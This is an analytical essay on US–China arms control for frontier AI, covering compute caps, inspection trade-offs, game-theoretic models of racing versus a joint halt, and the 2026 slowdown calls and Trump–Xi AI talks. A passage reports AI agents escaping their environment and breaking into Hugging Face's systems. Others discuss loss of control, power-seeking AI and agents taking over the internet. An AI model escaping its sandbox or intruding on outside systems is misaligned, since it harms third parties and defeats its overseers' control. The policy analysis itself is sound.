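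Ferguson argues that the Soviets in the early Cold War were not ready to discuss limits on strategic forces until they had caught up, whereas China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. But being behind gives a state reason to accept limits only if it expects to stay behind. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and if China expected to make enough advanced chips within a few years, it might also prefer to wait. If it expected the American lead to grow, it would have much more reason to accept a cap, but Washington would have less reason to offer one.

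### Missiles, defences and parity in 1972

The superpowers did reach an agreement once both could survive a first strike. Each was building missile defences, which threatened the other's ability to retaliate. Adding missiles cost less than building enough interceptors to stop them, so defences were likely to lead to more missiles on both sides. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 limited each side to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they agreed to reduce this to one site each. Since 100 interceptors could not stop thousands of warheads, both sides could rely on retaliation.

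Defensive realists expect this kind of restraint, because each government left its own cities exposed so that the other would feel less need to arm. It is also the closest precedent for Hendrycks and Khoja's advice that an AI leader leave its data centres vulnerable. But *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that the Nixon administration pursued advantage as well as disarmament and stability in the ABM negotiations.

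As part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), an interim agreement signed on the same day froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union 38 per cent more launchers than the United States, but launchers were only one measure of strength.

| Measure in 1972 | United States | Soviet Union | Limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers for long-range and submarine missiles | 1,710 | 2,358 | Yes |
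| Heavy bombers | About 450 | About 150 | No |
| Nuclear warheads on these forces | About 5,700 | About 2,500 | No |

The Americans could accept fewer launchers because they had more bombers and had begun putting several warheads on each missile. They had also stopped adding launchers in the 1960s, while the Soviet Union was still building, so the freeze restricted the Soviet side more. Under parity, neither side could escape retaliation, whatever the totals. Many senators still disliked the unequal limits, and Congress asked that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States. In 1974 the two governments settled on an equal ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers. By then the Soviet Union was preparing to put multiple warheads on its larger missiles, which would reduce the American advantage.

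A compute agreement could balance different strengths in the same way. Ferguson notes that China leads in electricity generation and in how fast it builds data centres, but trails in advanced chips. Negotiators might let the United States keep more chips and leave China free to add power stations and use AI more widely in its factories. The balance would not last long if either side caught up in the other's strongest area within a year or two.

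The ABM Treaty lasted until June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal. He argued that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. Offensive realists can point out that the United States left when Russia was too weak to punish it, and might not have dared to leave in 1972. Defensive realists can answer that a small defence against North Korea did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. But Russia later developed weapons suited to getting past defences, including the Burevestnik cruise missile, so the American decision had some of the effects the treaty was meant to prevent.

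The ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, which was ample because a missile shield would take years to build. But a state that left a compute cap could start a huge training run on the day its notice expired, using chips it already had. Notice would protect its rival only if the rival had kept enough chips and engineers to do the same.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Neither the Washington Treaty nor SALT I required inspectors on the other side's territory. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, and satellites could count missile silos. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to what they call the transparency–security trade-off. A state will accept limits only if it can detect cheating, but inspections that detect cheating may also expose weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit. Inspections can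 therefore give one side a relative gain.

In a simplified version of their model, a state that cheats has a 20 per cent chance of acquiring the banned weapon before the next check. The weapon would be worth 40 units and the attempt costs 2, so the state gains an average of 6 units by cheating, before counting any loss of the deal. It loses the deal's benefits, worth 10 units, if inspectors catch it or if it succeeds, because the finished weapon reveals the cheating. The state will comply if inspectors have at least a 50 per cent chance of noticing an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If the weapon were worth 50 units, inspectors would need a 75 per cent chance.

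Suppose that inspections thorough enough to catch more than 60 per cent of such attempts would also show the inspecting state where to strike. The two states can agree to ban the less valuable weapon but not the more valuable one, because any inspections strict enough for the second ban would reveal those targets.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections had no such side effect, a deal would always be possible, however decisive the weapon. Inspectors could see everything, so a state that cheated would be caught immediately and would be no further ahead than if it had armed without a deal. This is encouraging for AI, where governments fear that a short period of secret training could be decisive, only if the other state can respond as fast as it could have without the agreement. A government that had let its AI research teams break up under a cap could not respond that fast.

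Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods:

- Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him.
- Between the world wars, governments limited battleships but not aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked, but Britain did not want France to learn how low its military stocks had fallen.
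- In talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The treaty of 1987 used a sensor at a missile factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The 1987 treaty shows that better equipment and procedures can ease the trade-off. Politics probably helped too, as Mikhail Gorbachev had been in power for less than three years when he signed the treaty. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises Vaynman's later argument that uncertainty caused by domestic changes, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

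The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of it. Japan, for example, left the naval treaties because its navy no longer wanted the limits, even though battleships were easy to count. It went on to build the giant Yamato-class battleships in such secrecy that foreign intelligence services did not know how powerful the ships' guns were. A government that counted a rival's chips could similarly misjudge the capabilities of the rival's AI models.

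### What inspectors could learn from a data centre

Governments could roughly check a total cap with satellites and spies, but they could check a cap on training runs only if they knew what the chips were doing. An inspector who could read the code would see commercial secrets and perhaps military work. Detailed access would also reveal how to sabotage the data center, which would worry any government that took the threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* seriously.

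Private ownership may make this easier, although several works that Hatz reviews treat the role of private companies as a reason why nuclear controls will not transfer to AI. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites that play no part in a country's security. A data centre would fit that description if it served only shops and hospitals, but not if it also served an army or an intelligence agency. Governments could agree to keep military and intelligence work in separate buildings, but inspectors would then need a way to confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model there.

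Yonadav Shavit proposed a mechanism similar to the missile sensor in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. Developers would later show inspectors enough about their training runs to prove that the fingerprints came from permitted runs, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips.

Inspectors could need to check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and a developer uses 2,048 of them, as many as DeepSeek used for its V3 model, in a forbidden run. If each chip used in the run keeps a record of it, inspectors who check about 1,460 of the country's chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used. But they can sample only the chips they know about, and smugglers may have brought enough chips into China in 2024 alone for dozens of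 runs of that size. Governments would therefore have to track chips from the factory onwards and also find those that disappeared before the agreement began.

Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker is similarly hopeful and thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if states focus on hardware and prepare the methods early. Governments have not yet tried these methods on each other's frontier clusters, so their reliability against a determined state is unknown.

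### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The comparison between chips and uranium is weakest after training ends. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can easily copy them, which is impossible with enriched uranium. Running the copy takes far less compute than training the original, so a cap on training compute would do little to stop a dangerous model from spreading. This is a larger problem for a cap than detection, although chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

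Governments also disagree about the dangers of advanced AI, whereas after Hiroshima they all knew what an atomic bomb could do. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers backed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

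Hatz still defends the analogy, arguing that knowing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. The most important reason such a policy would fail is that AI is a general technology. Scrapping a battleship or leaving a missile unbuilt saved money and deprived civilians of almost nothing. Switching off a data centre might interrupt medical research, banking and office work along with any military project. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a dilemma for arms control in general, since states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

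The interwar powers could in principle have solved their problem with aircraft and tanks by banning all motorised vehicles. Coe and Vaynman point out that spies could easily have spotted violations of such a ban, but that it would also have meant giving up cars and lorries. A low cap on a country's total compute would likewise make violations easy to spot but restrict civilian uses. A cap on only the largest training runs would spare most of the economy, but inspectors would need to see much more.

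The civilian value of chips also makes it harder to agree on who gains from a compute cap. Japan and the United States both saved money when they stopped building battleships, and neither could make money by selling the ones it kept. Under a cap, countries would still earn money from the chips they were allowed. If China used its share to automate factories while American companies used theirs mostly for advertising, China could become stronger without breaking any rule. Negotiators would have to decide whether to compensate the United States or accept that a cap on training cannot equalise what countries do with the compute they keep.

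## The proposal that rivals hold back together

The treaties on battleships and missiles lasted as long as each government preferred limits to a race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the best reason not to race to superintelligence is how much the winner would gain. Advocates of racing often assume that a gain this large would keep any government from preferring limits.

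Katzke and Futerman borrow two premises from advocates of racing without endorsing either. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage over every other military. The other is that governments are rational, understand this and put their own survival first. They adopt the defensive realist view of states because Americans who favour a race usually justify it as protection against China, not as a bid for hegemony.

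### Three dangers in the racers' own premises

The first danger is war, since China would have the same motive to attack an American project as in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger, but find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide its project, but so large a project would be hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. The United States would also lose its lead if China could steal its model, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

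A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that if AI can give a state a decisive advantage, loss of control is both more likely and more harmful. An AI able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the state that owns it. It would also have to outclass the rival's best AI, which suggests very rapid improvement. Developers would then have little time to devise new methods of control, and the methods they had tested on weaker systems might fail.

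If the AI did stay under control, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but developers would have to design a superintelligence to refuse, and a secret race leaves little time to work out which orders it should reject. Structural realism does not account for this danger, because a dictatorship with superintelligence would be a very secure state. Only people who also care how their country is governed have this reason not to race.

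A state would have to survive all three dangers for victory to be worthwhile. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of surviving each, its chance of surviving all three would be only about 51 per cent. This argument is meant for people who already accept the case for a race. Anyone who expects AI to advance slowly and nuclear deterrence to hold has less reason to race and less to fear from a rival that does.

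### When a joint halt is better than a race

Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of a race differently, arguing that the United States could lose, provoke a war, or see AI escape human control. A simple example shows how the chances of losing the race and losing control combine.

Suppose a joint halt is worth 0 to each state, winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −10. Loss of control costs each of them 100, whoever built the AI. If p is a state's chance of winning when the AI stays under control, and q is the chance that it does not, the race is worth:

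(1 − q)(20p − 10) − 100q

At even odds, the possible gain and loss from the contest cancel out, leaving an expected payoff of −100q, so any chance of lost control makes a joint halt better. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects a payoff of 6 from a race that stays under control, so it prefers racing unless q exceeds about 5.7 per cent.

| State's chance of winning | Value of the race if the AI stays under control | When the state prefers a joint halt |
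|---|---|---|
| 20% | −6 | Always |
| 50% | 0 | At any chance of lost control |
| 60% | 2 | Above 2.0% |
| 80% | 6 | Above 5.7% |
| 90% | 8 | Above 7.4% |
| 100% | 10 | Above 9.1% |

The leader is the hardest to persuade because it gives up the most by stopping. If each government believed it had an 80 per cent chance of winning and put the chance of losing control at 4 per cent, both would refuse to stop.

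In Grieco's formula with k at 1, concern for relative gains raises the leader's threshold from 5.7 to about 15 per cent. A state that cared only about the gap would give no weight to a disaster that hurt both states equally. It would score winning as 20, losing as −20, and both loss of control and a halt as 0. If it had an 80 per cent chance of winning as long as control was kept, it would race even if loss of control were 99 per cent likely. Realists don't have to accept this measure, since Mearsheimer's states want power in order to survive. But officials who judge AI policy mainly by the distance between American and Chinese models use something close to it.

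### Whether the rivals could trust each other

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, in which each will hold back if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. On the reading that fits their text, a state that defects alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

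This is the weakest step in the argument. In the worked example, a state whose rival has stopped will win unless it loses control. If q is the chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 10 − 110q, which is better than a joint halt unless q is above 9.1 per cent. With even odds and a 5 per cent chance of losing control, the states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma.

When q, the chance of disaster, is above 9.1 per cent, the game becomes a stag hunt, but the trust it requires falls sharply as q rises. At even odds, a state should hold back only if it is at least 90 per cent confident in its rival when q is 10 per cent, but 40 per cent confidence is enough when q is 20 per cent. Katzke and Futerman's optimism about imperfect inspections is therefore justified only if q is high, and they decline to estimate it.

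They also describe a case in which a rational state races despite the danger. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, so it takes the 10 per cent risk. Inspections could change its decision by convincing it that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 per cent.

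A state that puts survival first will treat defeat as equal to extinction, which makes it want an agreement more but also makes the agreement harder to rely on. If losing the race is worth −100 in the worked example, even the leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning always prefers a joint halt. But at even odds of winning and a 20 per cent chance of lost control, the confidence each state needs that the other will hold back rises from 40 to about 79 per cent.

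Inspectors can reduce the temptation to cheat. With even odds and q at 5 per cent, racing alone is worth 4.5 to the cheater. If inspectors catch the cheating early and both states go back to racing, the cheater gets −5. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once inspectors have about a 47 per cent chance of catching it in time. They would need a better chance if a lone cheater could work more carefully than a state in a close race, because cheating would then be less dangerous.

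Katzke and Futerman think such inspections are feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. They take this test from Vaynman and Volpe, who are less hopeful about AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical and closely mixed. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable, for example with separate hardware or watermarks that others could check. Katzke and Futerman could reply that they want to control only the largest projects. But the companies nearest to superintelligence also sell their advanced models to the public, so those projects are harder to separate from the economy than Katzke and Futerman assume.

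A rival may also object that a halt would freeze the leader's advantage. Suppose stopping were worth 3 to the leader and −3 to the rival. A rival that expected even odds in a race would then accept a halt only if q were above 3 per cent, but the leader's threshold would fall from 5.7 to 2.8 per cent. A frozen lead can therefore make agreement easier, provided that the rival does not expect to overtake the leader soon. If the leader also insisted on terms that let its advantage grow, the rival would have much better reason to refuse.

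### Disagreement about the danger

All these thresholds depend on q, which nobody knows. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Power-seeking AI need not escape control, so the survey figure is not an estimate of q. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

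Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that humans cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that people once found viruses hard to conceive of too, and biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This comparison is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not show that the risk is above 5.7 per cent. An American official who expected to win and put the risk at 2 per cent could rationally reject a halt.

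The risk of losing control of AI also depends on how states behave. Rendall and colleagues argue that building powerful AI is faster and easier if its developers neglect safety. A race would take people and money away from safety research, encourage secrecy and tempt programmers to loosen restraints. They also liken advanced AI to the states in neorealist theory. Power and survival would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so it might seek both regardless of what its designers intended. Humans and AI could then face their own security dilemma, in which each had reason to strike first.

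Developers who all want to be careful may still disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one would go ahead. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore have to bind their companies to a common standard. If one country learned how to keep AI under control, it could also make others safer by publishing the method, which they would probably adopt.

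Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let many groups build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A halt would then delay the danger without removing it, and its value would depend on how much safety research people did in the meantime. This is partly why they think joint safety research might succeed even if other agreements fail.

### Competing and cooperating at once

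In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) propose that the United States keep competing with China while the two governments agree on measures against catastrophic accidents and misuse, which is more modest than a halt. Both countries want humanity to survive, and both would benefit from medical or scientific advances. Brundage and Werner think the two countries' interests diverge between these extremes, over relative gains and the distribution of power.

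They argue that export controls can delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it, so Washington should plan for both countries having it. They also argue that Washington should reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. If China's leaders thought their rule was at stake, they might cut corners on safety, put their resources behind a single national company, or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. They also think China could build a 5 or 10 gigawatt data centre much faster than the United States could. That claim matters in the worked example, because a leader whose chance of winning fell from 80 to 60 per cent would accept a halt at a 2 per cent risk.

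Beijing could easily dismiss an American promise not to threaten the Communist Party, since Washington would give up little by making it. Brundage and Werner want the two governments to verify each other's commitments, probably by tracking computing power. They suggest borrowing from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites. They also suggest that Washington pay to repair flaws in open-source software used around the world. These repairs would also help China but, like sharing safety research, would reveal little about American aims.

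### The calls of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and Willison counted 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

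The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces their reasoning that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

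A company can slow down on its own to some extent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki wrote afterwards that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

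The Hugging Face attack was also one of the two reasons that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave for slowing down when he published the essay on 12 September. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do whatever others did.
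- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei wanted a slower race, not a halt, and thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. In the worked example, a slower pace might cut the chance of losing control from 8 to 3 per cent while leaving the leader's chance of winning at 80 per cent. The leader's payoff from racing would then rise from −2.5 to 2.8, above the 0 it would get from a halt. The rival's payoff would also rise, from −13.5 to −8.8, but it would still much prefer that both sides stopped.

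Amodei also wanted to protect the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. Offensive realists would expect a leading state to offer limits on these terms, which preserve or improve its relative position.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about Anthropic. He agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company's call to slow down is weaker evidence of sacrifice if the slowdown would protect its position. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is stronger evidence, because the company made it without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

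### The answers from Washington and Beijing

Both governments rejected the plan within two days. On 14 September President Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The same day Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI. The state newspaper Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to contain China.

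Trump thus thought the plan would help China, while Beijing thought it would help the United States. They objected to different parts of it. Trump feared that American companies would slow down and Chinese companies would not. Beijing objected to restrictions on Chinese technology that would continue no matter how well China cooperated. A plan that slowed both countries and eased some of the chip controls would address Beijing's objection but strengthen Trump's.

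These answers fit the realist expectation that governments will judge a shared safety measure by who gains from it. But they are weak evidence, because neither government had an offer to consider and both risked nothing by dismissing a company's essay. Before the end of the month, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes American laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He still wants both talks with China and export controls.

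thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race by trying to stay in front. Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices with more force, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

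## The United States–China talks on AI in 2026

While American companies argued about how fast to develop AI, the American and Chinese governments discussed more modest measures. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and an American official says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. They announced no limit on how capable either country's AI may become.

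### From Lima to Beijing

The talks followed a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said that the two countries had never made this statement before. Asia Financial reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

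The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep to it and still use AI to interpret warnings of an attack or to choose targets. Neither government offered the other a way to check.

Officials had held the first government talks on AI in Geneva six months earlier. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to treat them partly as a way to stabilise relations, while Washington treated them more as a way to manage security risks. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

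Trump and Xi revived the idea of an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 19 May that they had agreed to hold one between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit stressed benefits for American workers, farmers and industry. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. She also thought the two governments meant different things by "strategic stability", a phrase they both used.

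The two governments also wanted different things from the AI talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the aim would be to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical rather than political discussions. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not discuss AI until 20 September, in New York, in talks that also covered trade (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

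### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published their agreements. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists plans to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The American text has the same two items but uses the term "super intelligence". Trump said Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

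Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which events would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A state that loses control of an AI agent for an hour could therefore stay silent without breaking the agreement.

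Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

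### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. They agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi also said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. He was speaking about AI in general and did not mention the armed forces.

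The claim about military decisions comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The omission is notable because Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration that day reaffirming that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

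Bessent had led the American side of the AI talks and counted the understanding among the trip's main achievements, so he had reason to describe it generously. Trump's statement that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*) partly supports Bessent's account, as does Xi's remark about human control. The presidents therefore probably discussed the subject, but nobody outside the governments can tell exactly what they promised.

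Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a target, while "major military actions" might cover only the start of a campaign. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which suggests the narrower meaning.

### Which items affect relative power

The agreements have very different consequences for the balance between the two countries.

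| Item | Public basis | What a state gives up | Effect on relative power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of AI incidents | Both governments' texts of September 2026 | Some secrecy about its own failures | Small, unless one side has to reveal much more than the other |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent's expectation on 10 November 2026 | Some knowledge of how to test models | Small, if they share methods and not results |
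| Human control of nuclear use | Both governments' accounts of the Lima meeting in 2024 | An option that neither has said it wants | Almost none |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview on 20 November 2026 | Possibly some speed in battle | Small for major operations, larger if it covers individual attacks |
| Limits on AI capability or on chip controls | No agreement | The leader's advantage, or the follower's chance to catch up | Large |

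An incident channel could help both sides avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, a risk that worries Xiao and her colleagues at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Suppose the channel prevents enough such mistakes to be worth 2 units a year to each state. The gap between their gains in Grieco's formula is then zero, so each state gains 2 whatever the value of k, its sensitivity to relative gains. By contrast, concern for relative gains can stop the leader in an uneven race from accepting an equal cap.

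The warnings must be believable, however, because a state that attacked on purpose could claim that it had lost control of its AI. Suppose China detects an intrusion by an American AI and thinks it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If Washington would report 80 per cent of accidents but also pass off 40 per cent of attacks as accidents, a report of an accident raises the chance that it was one from 50 to 67 per cent. If Washington would lie about only 10 per cent of attacks, the chance rises to 89 per cent. Sending technical evidence with the report would make lying harder, but it might also show the rival how the AI works.

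Once a channel exists, the absence of a report becomes more alarming. In the first version of the example, it lowers the chance that the intrusion was an accident from 50 to 25 per cent. A channel that states use only when convenient could therefore make some crises worse.

The two sides give up little by exchanging testing methods, as long as each keeps its results to itself. An American evaluator could explain how to check whether a model tries to escape its test environment without revealing how often American models do so. Sharing results would be more useful for any future limit on capability, but it would also show each government where its rival was ahead.

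Leaders can easily promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons because they have little wish to hand over the decision to use them. The same promise is harder to make for conventional forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents do. The Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, according to Frudd. If a human had to approve every attack, both armed forces might lose some of the speed they want from AI. Under the narrower meaning of human control, a president could approve an operation once and let drones choose a thousand targets.

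Human approval may also become a formality. Liao warns that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An inspector would find a human signature for every target even if an officer had approved 200 an hour, with 18 seconds for each.

### Why neither government offered to slow down

Neither government has published a commitment to slow development, despite calls that year for a slowdown. Trump's stated beliefs help explain the American position. Frudd quotes him as saying that the United States was leading "by a lot" and that "whoever wins SI wins". VOA reports that he called the technology "almost completely good". In the worked example of a joint halt, a state that expects to win and sees little danger of losing control has the weakest reason to stop.

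Concern for relative gains is only part of the explanation. Trump also said that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That objection is about America's own losses and would apply even without China. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he rejected global regulation of AI on the same day that he met Xi. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already said that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. An administration with that view would find it hard to accept foreign inspectors in American data centres, which a serious limit on AI would probably require.

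It is harder to explain why China has not publicly proposed a cap on frontier training, because the side more likely to lose a race has the stronger reason to ask for a halt. China has asked for cooperation on safety and objected to chip controls. It may expect to catch up, fear inspections, or doubt that the first superintelligence would decide which country dominates. China's plans emphasize wide use of AI, which fits the third explanation, though Beijing could also have raised limits in private.

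Both governments cooperated more readily on goods with little military value. Their September trade deal covered tariff cuts on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, while advanced chips stayed restricted. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Grieco's account predicts this division between non-sensitive goods and chips, since he expected states to be most sensitive to gaps in gains that convert easily into military capability.

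### RAND's forecast

RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation Across Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) offers a forecast to compare with these results. It considers five ways in which advanced AI could threaten national security:

- "wonder weapons" that give one side a sudden military advantage
- broad shifts in economic and military power
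- non-experts who gain the ability to make weapons of mass destruction
- AI systems that act on their own against human interests
- instability while states compete to develop the technology.

RAND saw strong reasons to compete over the first two and more common ground on non-experts and uncontrolled AI. Instability gives the rivals a shared interest in avoiding war, but their competition is what causes the instability.

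The talks largely followed this pattern. The governments accepted no limits that would affect a wonder weapon or the balance of power. Exchanges on testing and human control address AI that acts on its own, and the incident channel addresses instability. The two countries' armed forces also held a first working group meeting on crisis communication on 2–3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

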